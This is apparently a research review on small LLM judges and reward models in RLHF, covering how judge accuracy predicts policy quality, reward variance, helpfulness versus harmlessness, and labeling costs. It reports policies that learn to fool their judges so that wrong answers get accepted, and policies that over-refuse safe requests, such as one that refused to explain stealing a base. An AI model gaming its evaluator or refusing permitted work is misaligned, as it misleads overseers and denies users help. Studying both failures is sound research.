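The larger Qwen judges accepted fewer wrong answers than the smallest one, but they too accepted many more after the policy was trained against the small judge. The Llama judge's acceptance rate rose far less, so a judge from another family may provide a better check than a larger one from the same family. Changing families does not guarantee a better check, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge accepted even more wrong answers than the judge used in training. Requiring approval from all three of the Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma judges still let through 55 percent of the wrong answers.

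Changing how the judge worked had a much larger effect than changing its size. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers when asked to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer, but only 1.2 percent when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. The second method works only on questions with an answer to compare, and only as well as the judge can solve them. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so it cannot accept wrong answers more often than it makes errors itself, which was about 7 percent of the time here. On harder problems, a small judge would make more mistakes, and a larger judge would again have an advantage.

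## Does a judge's accuracy before training predict the policy it produces?

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of labeled pairs is only a loose guide to how well it will train a policy. It helps to separate good judges from poor ones, but judges with similar scores can produce very different policies, and sometimes the less accurate judge produces the better one. Developers usually accept or reject a small judge by this score, because measuring it takes far less compute than training a policy with each candidate. They may therefore reject a small judge that would have been good enough, or accept one that trains a poor policy.

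### Better labels and a less accurate reward model

Lee and colleagues directly tested whether more accurate labels lead to a better policy, using the two prompts mentioned earlier. The basic prompt asked PaLM 2 L which summary was better. The other gave detailed instructions and asked the judge to explain its thinking first, which raised agreement from 76.1 to 78.0 percent. People preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after a correction for length.

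The result supports accuracy as a predictor of policy quality, but it comes from only one policy per prompt. The two policies won 67 and 63 percent of comparisons against the supervised starting point. In the main experiment, labels from the same detailed prompt had led to a win rate of 71 percent, so separate evaluations can differ by as much as these two policies did.

The reward model trained on the better labels, by contrast, was the less accurate one (74.2 against 77.9 percent), so a developer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the one that trained the worse policy. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy is correlated with its usefulness but may not measure it well, and that judging a reward model ultimately requires training a policy with it and having people evaluate that policy.

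### Judges that reason first

Raychev and colleagues found a larger reversal in their story-writing experiments. They trained two versions of the judge at each size, one that gave only a verdict and one that wrote out its reasoning first. The reasoning version matched the gold evaluator's labels more often at every size, but the policy trained with the verdict-only version reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight settings.

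| Policy | Judge | Lead of the verdict-only version (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67 percent. Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, though the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others.

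Higher accuracy did not guarantee a lasting benefit among the reasoning judges either. Training had made the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge far more accurate, but the policy trained with the improved judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the off-the-shelf judge was rated 542.

Raychev and colleagues also saved copies of this judge at seven points during its training and used them to train policies. The copy that was 79.2 percent accurate produced a better policy than the final copy, which was 82.3 percent accurate. The two copies were only 50 training steps apart, and without repeated runs, the difference between their policies could be due to chance.

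The verdict-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Because of this difference in training, these results do not show that reasoning makes a judge worse at training policies. In the experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the reasoning judges learned from a gold evaluator's reasoning, and the policies they trained received higher gold scores than policies trained by judges without reasoning.

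The gold evaluator may also have favored the verdict-only judges' policies, since it was itself a verdict-only model trained by imitation. A different evaluator rated the two kinds of policy almost equally. But the gold evaluator supplied both the labels that defined accuracy and the ratings of the policies, and the order by accuracy was still the reverse of the order by rating. A judge's agreement with an evaluator on human-written stories therefore did not predict how highly that evaluator would rate the policy the judge trained.

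### How closely accuracy tracks policy quality

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured the relationship across many reward models. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. Each copy in turn served as the gold evaluator for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they compared the improvement from training on the reward model with the improvement from training on the gold evaluator itself:

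$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy trained on the reward model, and $\pi^*$ is the policy trained on the gold evaluator.

With PPO, this share had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench. The correlation was 0.75 with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of $n$ responses and the policy does not change. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. All ten reward models had the same size and architecture and differed mainly in label noise. The judges that developers choose between in practice differ in many more ways, so accuracy may predict even less about the policies they produce.

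Benchmark scores predicted policy quality less well when people evaluated the policies. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a base model with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users compare the resulting policies. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies. Higher accuracy may not have caused this, because other differences between reward models can easily outweigh small differences in their scores.

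*R-Align* (2026) describes a similar failure with two judges of different sizes, Qwen3-14B and the 32-billion-parameter RRM-32B, which scored about the same on three benchmarks. The researchers used each judge to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks kept improving with the smaller judge and collapsed with the larger one. The result shows that judges with similar benchmark scores can produce policies of very different quality. It does not show that a smaller judge is safer, because the two judges also differ in training.

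How well a judge's accuracy predicts the result also depends on how the reward model is used. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark strongly predict the results of best-of-$n$ sampling. In RLHF, the results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same line of models. A benchmark score can't reflect this because it is computed without the policy.

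Accuracy can be a good predictor in other fields. *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between the accuracy of reward models and the performance of simulated robots trained with them. The paper measured accuracy by how close the predicted rewards were to the true ones, whereas agreement on preference pairs depends only on which response scores higher.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some of a judge's wrong rankings don't harm training, and some even help, although ordinary accuracy counts them all equally. For example, misordering two responses that the policy would almost never write makes little difference. Weighting errors by their expected harm to training usually made accuracy correlate better with the policy's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

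### The spread of the scores

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly. In reinforcement learning, a response becomes more likely when it scores above the policy's average and less likely when it scores below. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, the policy barely changes, even if the tiny differences are all in the right direction. They measure the spread by the reward variance,

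$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two responses that the policy $\pi$ writes independently to the prompt $x$. They prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses, and two judges both rank them correctly, so both are 100 percent accurate. One judge scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, while the other scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The variance of the first judge's scores is 2,500 times as large, so the minimum time is about 14 times as long with the second judge. The actual times may differ by more or less, since the formula gives only a lower limit.

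Multiplying a reward model's scores by a constant greater than one would increase their variance without making the reward model better, so Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, a reward model with low variance separates some responses well, but not the ones that the policy being trained tends to write. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another.

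Their experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy itself and from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores while keeping their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
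|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models. Even the uncompressed true reward, with a variance of 0.256, did worse than one of the trained reward models for the first couple of passes through the data. The less accurate reward models lost this advantage with longer training, because the true quality of the policies they trained leveled off sooner and could then fall.

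Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94, while accuracy alone had a negative one. That negative correlation depends heavily on the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so we can't tell from these runs which of the two helped.

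High variance in a reward model's scores is also no use if the scores are inaccurate. When Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several policies, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance with every policy. The reward it assigned rose the most in training, but the true reward did not.

Spread may help explain the odd result from Lee and colleagues. A judge that has just written out why the second summary is better will probably put nearly all its probability on "2", so the detailed prompt may have produced more decisive soft labels. A reward model trained on those labels would space its scores further apart and could train a policy faster despite being less accurate. Nobody has tested this explanation. Spread cannot explain the reversal that Raychev and colleagues found, because their judges picked winners without giving scores.

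### Ties between responses

GRPO rescales the scores within each group of responses, which should make a narrow spread less of a problem. But if the judge gives every response in a group the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how ties affect training on medical and scientific questions. The judges scored each response on a list of criteria, using either a yes-or-no verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each criterion. A 120-billion-parameter model graded the trained policies, and a majority vote of three strong models determined whether the judges' verdicts were correct.

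Ratings produced fewer ties than yes-or-no verdicts with both judges, but the more accurate format often did not produce the better policy. With a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, by about one point on average. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings but produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. Ratings may be useful only when the judge is good enough to make the finer distinctions they require.

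Accuracy better predicted the effects of the other changes that Zhang and colleagues tested. Asking a judge to assess all the criteria at once lowered its accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced worse policies in ten of 16 comparisons. Asking for the verdict before the written critique tended to improve both accuracy and policies. The order mattered most for the small judge, whose policies averaged 34.1 percent when the critique came first and 35.9 percent when the verdict did. The larger judge's policies averaged 35.2 and 35.3 percent, respectively. This small change in instructions removed the larger judge's advantage, although the two judges also come from different model families.

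### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

Testing judges on the policy's own responses can change which one looks best. In the table from Razin and colleagues, the ranking of the trained reward models nearly reverses when accuracy is measured on the policy's responses instead of other models' responses. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was the most accurate of the five on those responses and the least accurate on the policy's. They found that reward models like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

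Wen and colleagues found less benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. With PPO, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, which is within the uncertainty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Their results probably differ from those of Razin and colleagues because the two groups made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues trained all of theirs on the same responses, so none was especially suited to the policy. A small judge and a large one from different developers are likely to have different training data, so comparing them is closer to the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

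Wang looked for measurements of the policy's first answers that would predict how thoroughly it would later fool its judge. Using eight settings with known results, Wang compared eight candidate measurements with three simpler ones, including the judge's AUC. The best candidate, the calibration slope, measures how quickly the odds of an answer being correct rise with the judge's score. Its rank correlation with the fooled share was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

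Wang then froze the prediction formulas and tested them on three new judges. Ranking the judges by AUC put all three in the right order, while ranking them by calibration slope got one pair wrong. The slope's predictions of the fooled share were off by 19 percentage points on average, and AUC's by about 10. But a random guess would order three judges correctly one time in six, so the test cannot show that AUC is the better predictor. It also doesn't support the calibration slope, which had looked better on the results used to select it.

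AUC was a fairly good predictor across all seven judges that Wang paired with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. It had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the fooled share, and Wang's results imply one of 0.93 with the policy's accuracy at step 150. These correlations may not hold for other tasks, because every judge answered the same yes-or-no question about mathematics problems. None of the judges detectably improved this policy, so AUC predicted only how much they harmed it.

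### Checks before adopting a small judge

A developer can start by testing the small judge on the policy's own responses to the training prompts. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted policy quality better when the test set had more responses per prompt, even with the same total number of responses or labels. For PPO, the most useful pairs had a winner from among the best responses and a middling loser, probably because training moves the policy toward the best responses. The test should also match the purpose of the training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models capture individual users' preferences, reports that its scores predict policy quality much better than other benchmarks' scores do. The sample must also be large enough. With 1,000 pairs, sampling error alone can move an accuracy of 77 percent by about 2.6 points in either direction.

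If the judge gives scores, the developer should also check how often different responses get the same score, which requires no human labels. If there are many groups of tied responses, the developer has reason to try ratings or a different prompt before paying for a larger judge. The developer should then check accuracy again, since ratings did not help the 3-billion-parameter judge.

Neither check can replace trial runs with the small judge and a larger one, using the same policy and training method planned for the full run. The developer should compare the two resulting policies at several points during training, because their ranking may change. The model used to compare their responses should come from a different family than the judges, and people should also compare at least a sample. If the small judge's scores keep rising while these independent results level off or fall, its accuracy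 on the original test set doesn't justify continuing to train with it.

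## Does judge size matter more for helpfulness or for harmlessness?

Judge size matters about equally for helpfulness and harmlessness when a judge learns each one separately from human labels. Its effects differ when training has to make a policy both safe and useful. In an OpenAI experiment, policies were about equally safe regardless of judge size, but those trained with small judges refused more harmless requests.

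### Two labeling tasks

Much of the evidence comes from two datasets of conversations that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For the helpful dataset, crowd workers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. For the harmless dataset, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response, so the "preferred" response in each harmless pair is the one they didn't choose. Workers mostly decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful.

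Each conversation continued from the response the worker chose, so conversations in the helpfulness data tended to get better, while those in the harmlessness data tended to get worse. As a result, many harmlessness pairs probably contain a bad response and a worse one, with few examples of an excellent reply to a dangerous request.

Harmlessness could be easier for a small judge to assess because refusals are short and use the same few phrases. A judge that always preferred a refusal would often pick the less harmful response, whereas judging helpfulness can require knowing whether an answer is correct. But harm also depends on context and intent. A worried parent or someone planning to hurt a neighbor could ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and a small judge may react only to the word "dangerous".

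### Agreement by judge size

The most direct comparison comes from Afzali and colleagues, whose average agreement figures appeared earlier. These are the separate results for the two tasks:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| 1.5B | 65.9% | 64.7% |
| 3B | 66.6% | 65.3% |
| 7B | 67.1% | 67.2% |

From the smallest judge to the largest, agreement rises by 3.6 points for harmlessness and 4.0 for helpfulness, or about one point per doubling for both. Harmlessness gains most in the first step and then levels off, while helpfulness gains almost two points in the last step. These differences are too small to show that harmlessness takes less capacity to learn, though the pattern would fit that explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, the 0.5-billion-parameter judge's harmlessness score is 65.3 percent instead of 63.5, which would halve the harmlessness gain.

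The even smaller OPT-125M matched 67 to 69 percent of the harmless labels, depending on the table, which is at least as many as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. It was two to three percentage points behind Qwen on the helpful labels. This is a stronger hint that judge size matters more for helpfulness, but the two judges come from different model families, so size is not the only difference between them.

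More human labels helped about as much as more parameters. When Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M on 30 percent of the labels instead of 10, its agreement rose by 4.6 points for harmlessness and 3.4 for helpfulness. Going from 30 to 50 percent brought no further improvement.

The earlier results from Le and colleagues also show no consistent difference between the tasks. With human labels, the larger Llama model beat the smaller one by 3.1 points on helpfulness and 2.5 on harmlessness, and the larger Qwen3 model beat the smaller one by 0.2 points on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness.

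As before, noise in the human labels makes these gains look smaller than they are. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers only about 63 percent of the time. If both groups were equally reliable, a one-point gain in a judge's agreement with the workers would mean a gain of about two points in its accuracy. The 63 percent figure covers helpfulness and harmlessness together. If the workers were less reliable on one of them, the same gain in agreement would mean a larger gain in accuracy on that task.

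### One judge for both tasks

Size may matter more when a single judge has to learn both tasks, because the two sets of labels often conflict. Helpfulness labels favor doing what the user asks, while harmlessness labels often favor declining. Bai, Jones and colleagues found that preference models (their term for reward models) trained mainly on one task did much worse than chance on the other. When they trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on mixtures of the two kinds of labels, the larger models did better on both tasks at once, and their results depended much less on the proportions of the mixture.

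Small judges seem to lose accuracy when they are trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In tests by Afzali and colleagues, OPT-125M averaged 66.7 percent accuracy when trained on each task separately and 63.8 percent when trained on the combined data, even though the combined set had twice as many pairs. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge lost only one point, from 64.2 to 63.2 percent. Afzali and colleagues did not report this comparison for larger judges. A developer using a very small judge may do better with a separate one for each task, provided there is another way to identify which prompts need the safety judge.

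### Prompted judges and reasoning about harm

Larger models are clearly better at recognizing harm when they haven't been trained on labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on 438 pairs of responses that the company's researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The best models already scored well over 90 percent on an older set of 221 pairs, so the researchers added 217 harder ones. Most of these were subtle tests of harmlessness, including some in which a harmless and helpful reply should beat an evasive one.

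Accuracy rose with model size. Asking the larger models to reason before choosing raised their accuracy significantly further, and averaging over five samples of reasoning added a little more. Based on the trend, the researchers expected prompted models above 52 billion parameters to compete with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

They also asked models whether the assistant had behaved harmfully in 254 conversations, and which of nine kinds of harm appeared in another 287. Again, more capable models did better. The first test used only conversations that two people had both rated at an extreme of the scale, so it left out borderline cases. It was still tricky for small models because the user was usually trying to cause harm, and the judge had to assess only the assistant.

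These results show that larger prompted judges are better at recognizing harm. They don't show whether size helps more with harmlessness than with helpfulness, because the 438 pairs mix the two. Tests by Jayarao and colleagues showed that very small prompted judges struggle with safety.

### Policies trained on the two kinds of label

In an earlier table, the policies that Afzali and colleagues trained on small judges' labels did slightly better on average than those trained on human labels. These are the separate win rates over the supervised starting point, scored by the gold reward model. OPT-125M was the judge for the OPT policy and Qwen2.5-0.5B for the Qwen policy.

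| Data | OPT-1.3B, judge's labels | OPT-1.3B, human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, judge's labels | Qwen2.5-7B, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 67.4% | 66.2% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Helpful | 66.8% | 66.4% | 52.3% | 54.4% |
| Both | 65.9% | 64.4% | 63.2% | 61.8% |

On average, policies trained on the judges' labels scored about 1.5 points higher than those trained on human labels on the harmless and combined data, and 0.9 points lower on the helpful data. The lower helpful score comes entirely from the Qwen policy. These are single runs, and scores in this paper vary by far more than these differences. For the two policies trained on human labels for the combined data, this table gives 64.4 and 61.8 percent, but another gives 71.5 and 71.1 percent for what appears to be the same experiment. The results therefore can't show that small judges are better suited to harmlessness. One general-purpose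 reward model also graded both tasks, so a high score on the harmless prompts may partly reflect general quality.

With a large judge, the difference between the tasks was much bigger. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 L to label both of Anthropic's datasets, and people evaluated the resulting policies. The last two columns show the win rate over the starting model for helpfulness and the harmless rate for harmlessness. The starting model's harmless rate was 64 percent.

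| Task | Judge's best agreement | Reward model accuracy, judge's labels | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Policy, judge's labels | Policy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 69.1% | 67.8% | 76.0% | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless | 72.1% | 69.7% | 72.1% | 88% | 76% |

For helpfulness, the policies trained on human labels and on the judge's labels did not differ significantly, with a 52 to 48 percent split in a direct comparison. For harmlessness, the judge's labels were clearly better. The starting model gave a harmless response 64 percent of the time, the policy trained on human labels 76 percent, and the policy trained on the judge's labels 88 percent. Correcting for length changed the last two rates only slightly, to 78 and 91 percent, so length does not explain the gap.

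Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the judge's agreement on harmlessness from 69.4 to 72.1 percent but lowered it on helpfulness from 67.8 to 66.8 percent. Lee and colleagues varied the judge's size only for summaries, so their results don't show whether using PaLM 2 XS as the judge would have produced an equally harmless policy.

### Better labels or more cautious ones?

The reward model trained on the judge's labels agreed with Anthropic's annotators less often than the one trained on human labels did, so closer agreement with the annotators cannot explain the judge's advantage on harmlessness. The judge may have been right where the annotators were wrong, or it may have favored refusals more than they did. The harmless rate cannot separate these explanations, because a polite refusal counts as much as a careful and useful answer.

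A policy can score perfectly on safety and be almost useless. This happened to Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, when they trained a policy at OpenAI on human safety labels. Their first attempt refused every safe request in the evaluation and had a perfect safety score. Only a third of the safe requests in the training data had come with a refusal marked as a bad response, so the reward model had not learned that refusing could be wrong. The researchers added more such examples and trained it again. In human evaluations, they compared the corrected policy with one whose safety training used an AI judge:

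| Policy | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With an AI judge for safety | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Human labels were the more cautious source here. They had a similar effect at Anthropic, where crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies and the resulting policy often declined to discuss sensitive topics. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's. For each pair of responses, the judge received one of 16 written principles, some of which included instructions to avoid preachy or overly reactive responses. The new policy was almost never evasive, and crowd workers rated it as more harmless than the policy trained on human labels. However, the workers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses,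 which favored the new policy.

AI labels can produce excessive caution too. When Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained for too long, the policy became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A judge that reasoned before labeling gave probabilities near 0 or 100 percent, which led to more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 40 to 60 percent helped. How cautious a policy becomes depends heavily on the instructions and training. The 88 percent harmless rate could reflect better labels, more refusals or both.

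### Larger judges and over-refusal

Mu and colleagues tested the effect of judge size on safety and over-refusal separately. Their judge, which they call a grader, answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains an apology, criticizes the user or includes disallowed content. The policy's reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where $r_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on human judgments of helpfulness, and the $\phi_i$ are probabilities based on the grader's answers. The weights $w_i$ are fitted so that the total reward ranks sample responses in the order the safety rules require. The grader assesses new responses throughout reinforcement learning, so it is a live judge.

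The researchers used four graders, the largest about the size of GPT-4. The others took roughly 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 percent of its training compute. Before training any policies, the researchers measured how often a flawed response received a higher reward than the ideal one.

| Grader | Requests to refuse | Self-harm requests | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSmall | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
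| Medium | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The self-harm column covers requests that call for an empathetic refusal. With the Small grader, the reward was almost never wrong on requests that the policy should simply refuse, but it was wrong on safe requests about one time in six.

Mu and colleagues used each grader to train a medium-sized policy, and the trained policies followed the same pattern. With larger graders, safety stayed about constant, while the policies refused safe requests less often. The style of the refusals was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle ones and good again with the largest. They suggest that small graders mostly encourage refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well, and that with somewhat better graders it learns to refuse less often but does not yet learn good style.

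This is the best evidence that a larger judge matters more for keeping a policy helpful than for making it safe. But each policy was first trained to imitate ideal responses, including refusals, written by a large model. It may therefore have been fairly safe before the judge had any influence, which would hide a safety benefit of a larger judge. The largest judge also scored the finished policies using the same kind of questions.

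The graders' accuracy on individual questions is misleading evidence that judge size matters more for helpfulness than for harmlessness. The Small grader was right 92.5 percent of the time about whether a response contained disallowed content, close to the Large grader's 96.9 percent. On whether a response fully met the request, Small scored 61.8 percent, compared with Large's 82.9 percent. XSmall scored 7.4 and 37.0 percent on the same two questions, so its scores and Small's add up to about 100 percent on each, as they do on most of the 21 questions. This would happen if XSmall nearly always answered yes and Small nearly always answered no. Few of the test responses contained disallowed content, so a grader could score above 90 percent on that question by always answering no. A grader that leans toward one answer can still help rank responses, because the reward uses its probabilities instead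 of a yes or no.

### How developers divide the two tasks

Both companies used human judgments for helpfulness and a model's judgments for harmlessness. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained one preference model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Mu and colleagues kept a reward model based on human helpfulness labels, added the grader for safety, and used a separate moderation model to find safety-relevant prompts. They needed only 518 hand-labeled responses to tune the grader's instructions. They argue that their method suits safety because developers can write explicit rules for the desired behavior, which is harder for something like essay quality.

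This division does not depend on small judges being adequate for harmlessness. OpenAI used its largest grader for the main results. In 2026, Le and colleagues found that small fine-tuned judges labeled safety pairs about as usefully as people did. However, the researchers trained only reward models on those labels, so they could not see whether a policy would start refusing safe requests.

A developer who uses a small judge for safety labeling should test whether the policy refuses safe requests that sound dangerous. OpenAI's policy trained on human safety labels refused to explain how to steal a base in baseball.

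## What does a label cost from each source, and what quality does it buy?

At late-2026 prices, a frontier model labels a pair of short texts for about two cents, and a small open model does it for less than a hundredth of a cent. A human label cost about 67 cents in 2023. The judge's size therefore has little effect on the bill for a developer who labels a dataset once. The larger costs come from human labels for training a judge, from long reasoning, and from running a judge throughout training.

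### The price of one comparison

Hosted models charge for the tokens they read and write. If a prompted judge sees each pair in both orders, one label costs

$$c = 2\,(n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of input and output tokens and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token. Lee and colleagues worked this out for their Reddit summaries in 2023. Their prompt averaged 830 tokens and the judge's explanation 61. GPT-4 cost 30 dollars per million input tokens and 60 dollars per million output tokens, so a label cost

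$$2 \times \frac{830 \times 30 + 61 \times 60}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.057 \text{ dollars}$$

The estimate of the human price uses the rates of Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. A post with its two summaries averaged 304 words, or about six units, so a human label cost $0.55 to $0.78. The midpoint, $0.67, is about 12 times the price of a GPT-4 label.

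The GPT-4 figure seems to count only one reading of the prompt in each order. But the judge read the prompt twice, once to write its explanation and again, with the explanation attached, to choose. At full price, the second reading would raise the cost to about $0.11, still a sixth of the human price.

The cost estimate for human labels leaves out annotator training and the higher pay of experts, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only one person's rating per pair. When they evaluated their policies, they had three people rate each example, which would cost about $2 per example at the same rate.

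The price of a human label today depends mainly on who does the work and how long it takes. If a crowd worker earns $15 an hour and spends two minutes comparing a pair of answers, the label costs $0.50 before any platform fee. If an expert earns $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes checking two technical answers, the label costs $25. These wages and times are assumptions, not market rates, but they show how one human label can cost fifty times as much as another.

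### Prices in late 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices that frontier model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists GPT-6 Luna, a cheap hosted model, at $0.10 and $0.50 in October 2026. OpenAI's *Pricing* still lists GPT-4 at its 2023 rate.

An open model has no price per token, so its cost depends on the rent and speed of the hardware. Suppose a GPU costs 2 dollars an hour, and an 8-billion-parameter judge running on it reads 20,000 tokens per second and writes 2,000 across many simultaneous requests. A label then takes

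$$2 \times \left(\frac{830}{20{,}000} + \frac{61}{2{,}000}\right) \approx 0.144 \text{ seconds}$$

of GPU time, so the GPU produces about 25,000 labels an hour. At half that speed the cost would double, and it would still be tiny.

The table uses the 2023 token counts for every judge, although models split text into tokens somewhat differently. The last column replaces the 61-token explanation with 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

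| Source | 1,000 labels, short explanation (dollars) | 1,000 labels, long reasoning (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator, 2023 | 670 | |
| GPT-4 | 57 | 290 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 | 173 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.23 | 2.17 |
| Open model, 8B, rented GPU | 0.08 | 1.16 |

Fable 5.2, the frontier model, costs about 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, while Luna costs only about three times as much as the open model. A developer labeling 50,000 pairs with short explanations would pay about 900 dollars for Fable 5.2, 11 dollars for Luna and 4 dollars for the open model. Choosing the open model over Luna would save about 7 dollars, but setting up the rented GPU could easily take more than that in engineering time.

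Developers who can wait for their labels pay less. Google offers a 50 percent discount on batched requests, and Anthropic's rate card lists the same discount for Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists discounts on its newest models of 30 percent for background requests completed within two hours and 40 percent for those completed within eight.

### Longer reasoning and repeated votes

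Adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning makes a label from either hosted 2026 model cost nearly ten times as much, because output tokens cost more than input tokens. With about 8,200 tokens of reasoning in each order, a label from Fable 5.2 would cost as much as a human label did in 2023.

Using a larger open judge can improve accuracy more cheaply than adding reasoning. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge with reasoning came within about a point of a 4-billion-parameter judge without it. If costs scale with parameter count, 1,000 labels would cost about $0.25 from the smaller judge with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, but at most $0.04 from the larger judge without reasoning.

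Extra spending can also make labels worse. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L write 16 explanations for each order of a pair, sampled with some randomness, and averaged the preferences. Agreement with annotators fell from 78.0 percent with a single explanation to between 72.8 and 76.2 percent, depending on the amount of randomness. At GPT-4's prices, 16 explanations per order would cost $0.91, more than a human label. Adding eight worked examples to a detailed prompt lengthened every request and lowered agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. A developer should test longer prompts or more samples on a few hundred labeled pairs before paying for them on a whole dataset.

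### The human labels inside a fine-tuned judge

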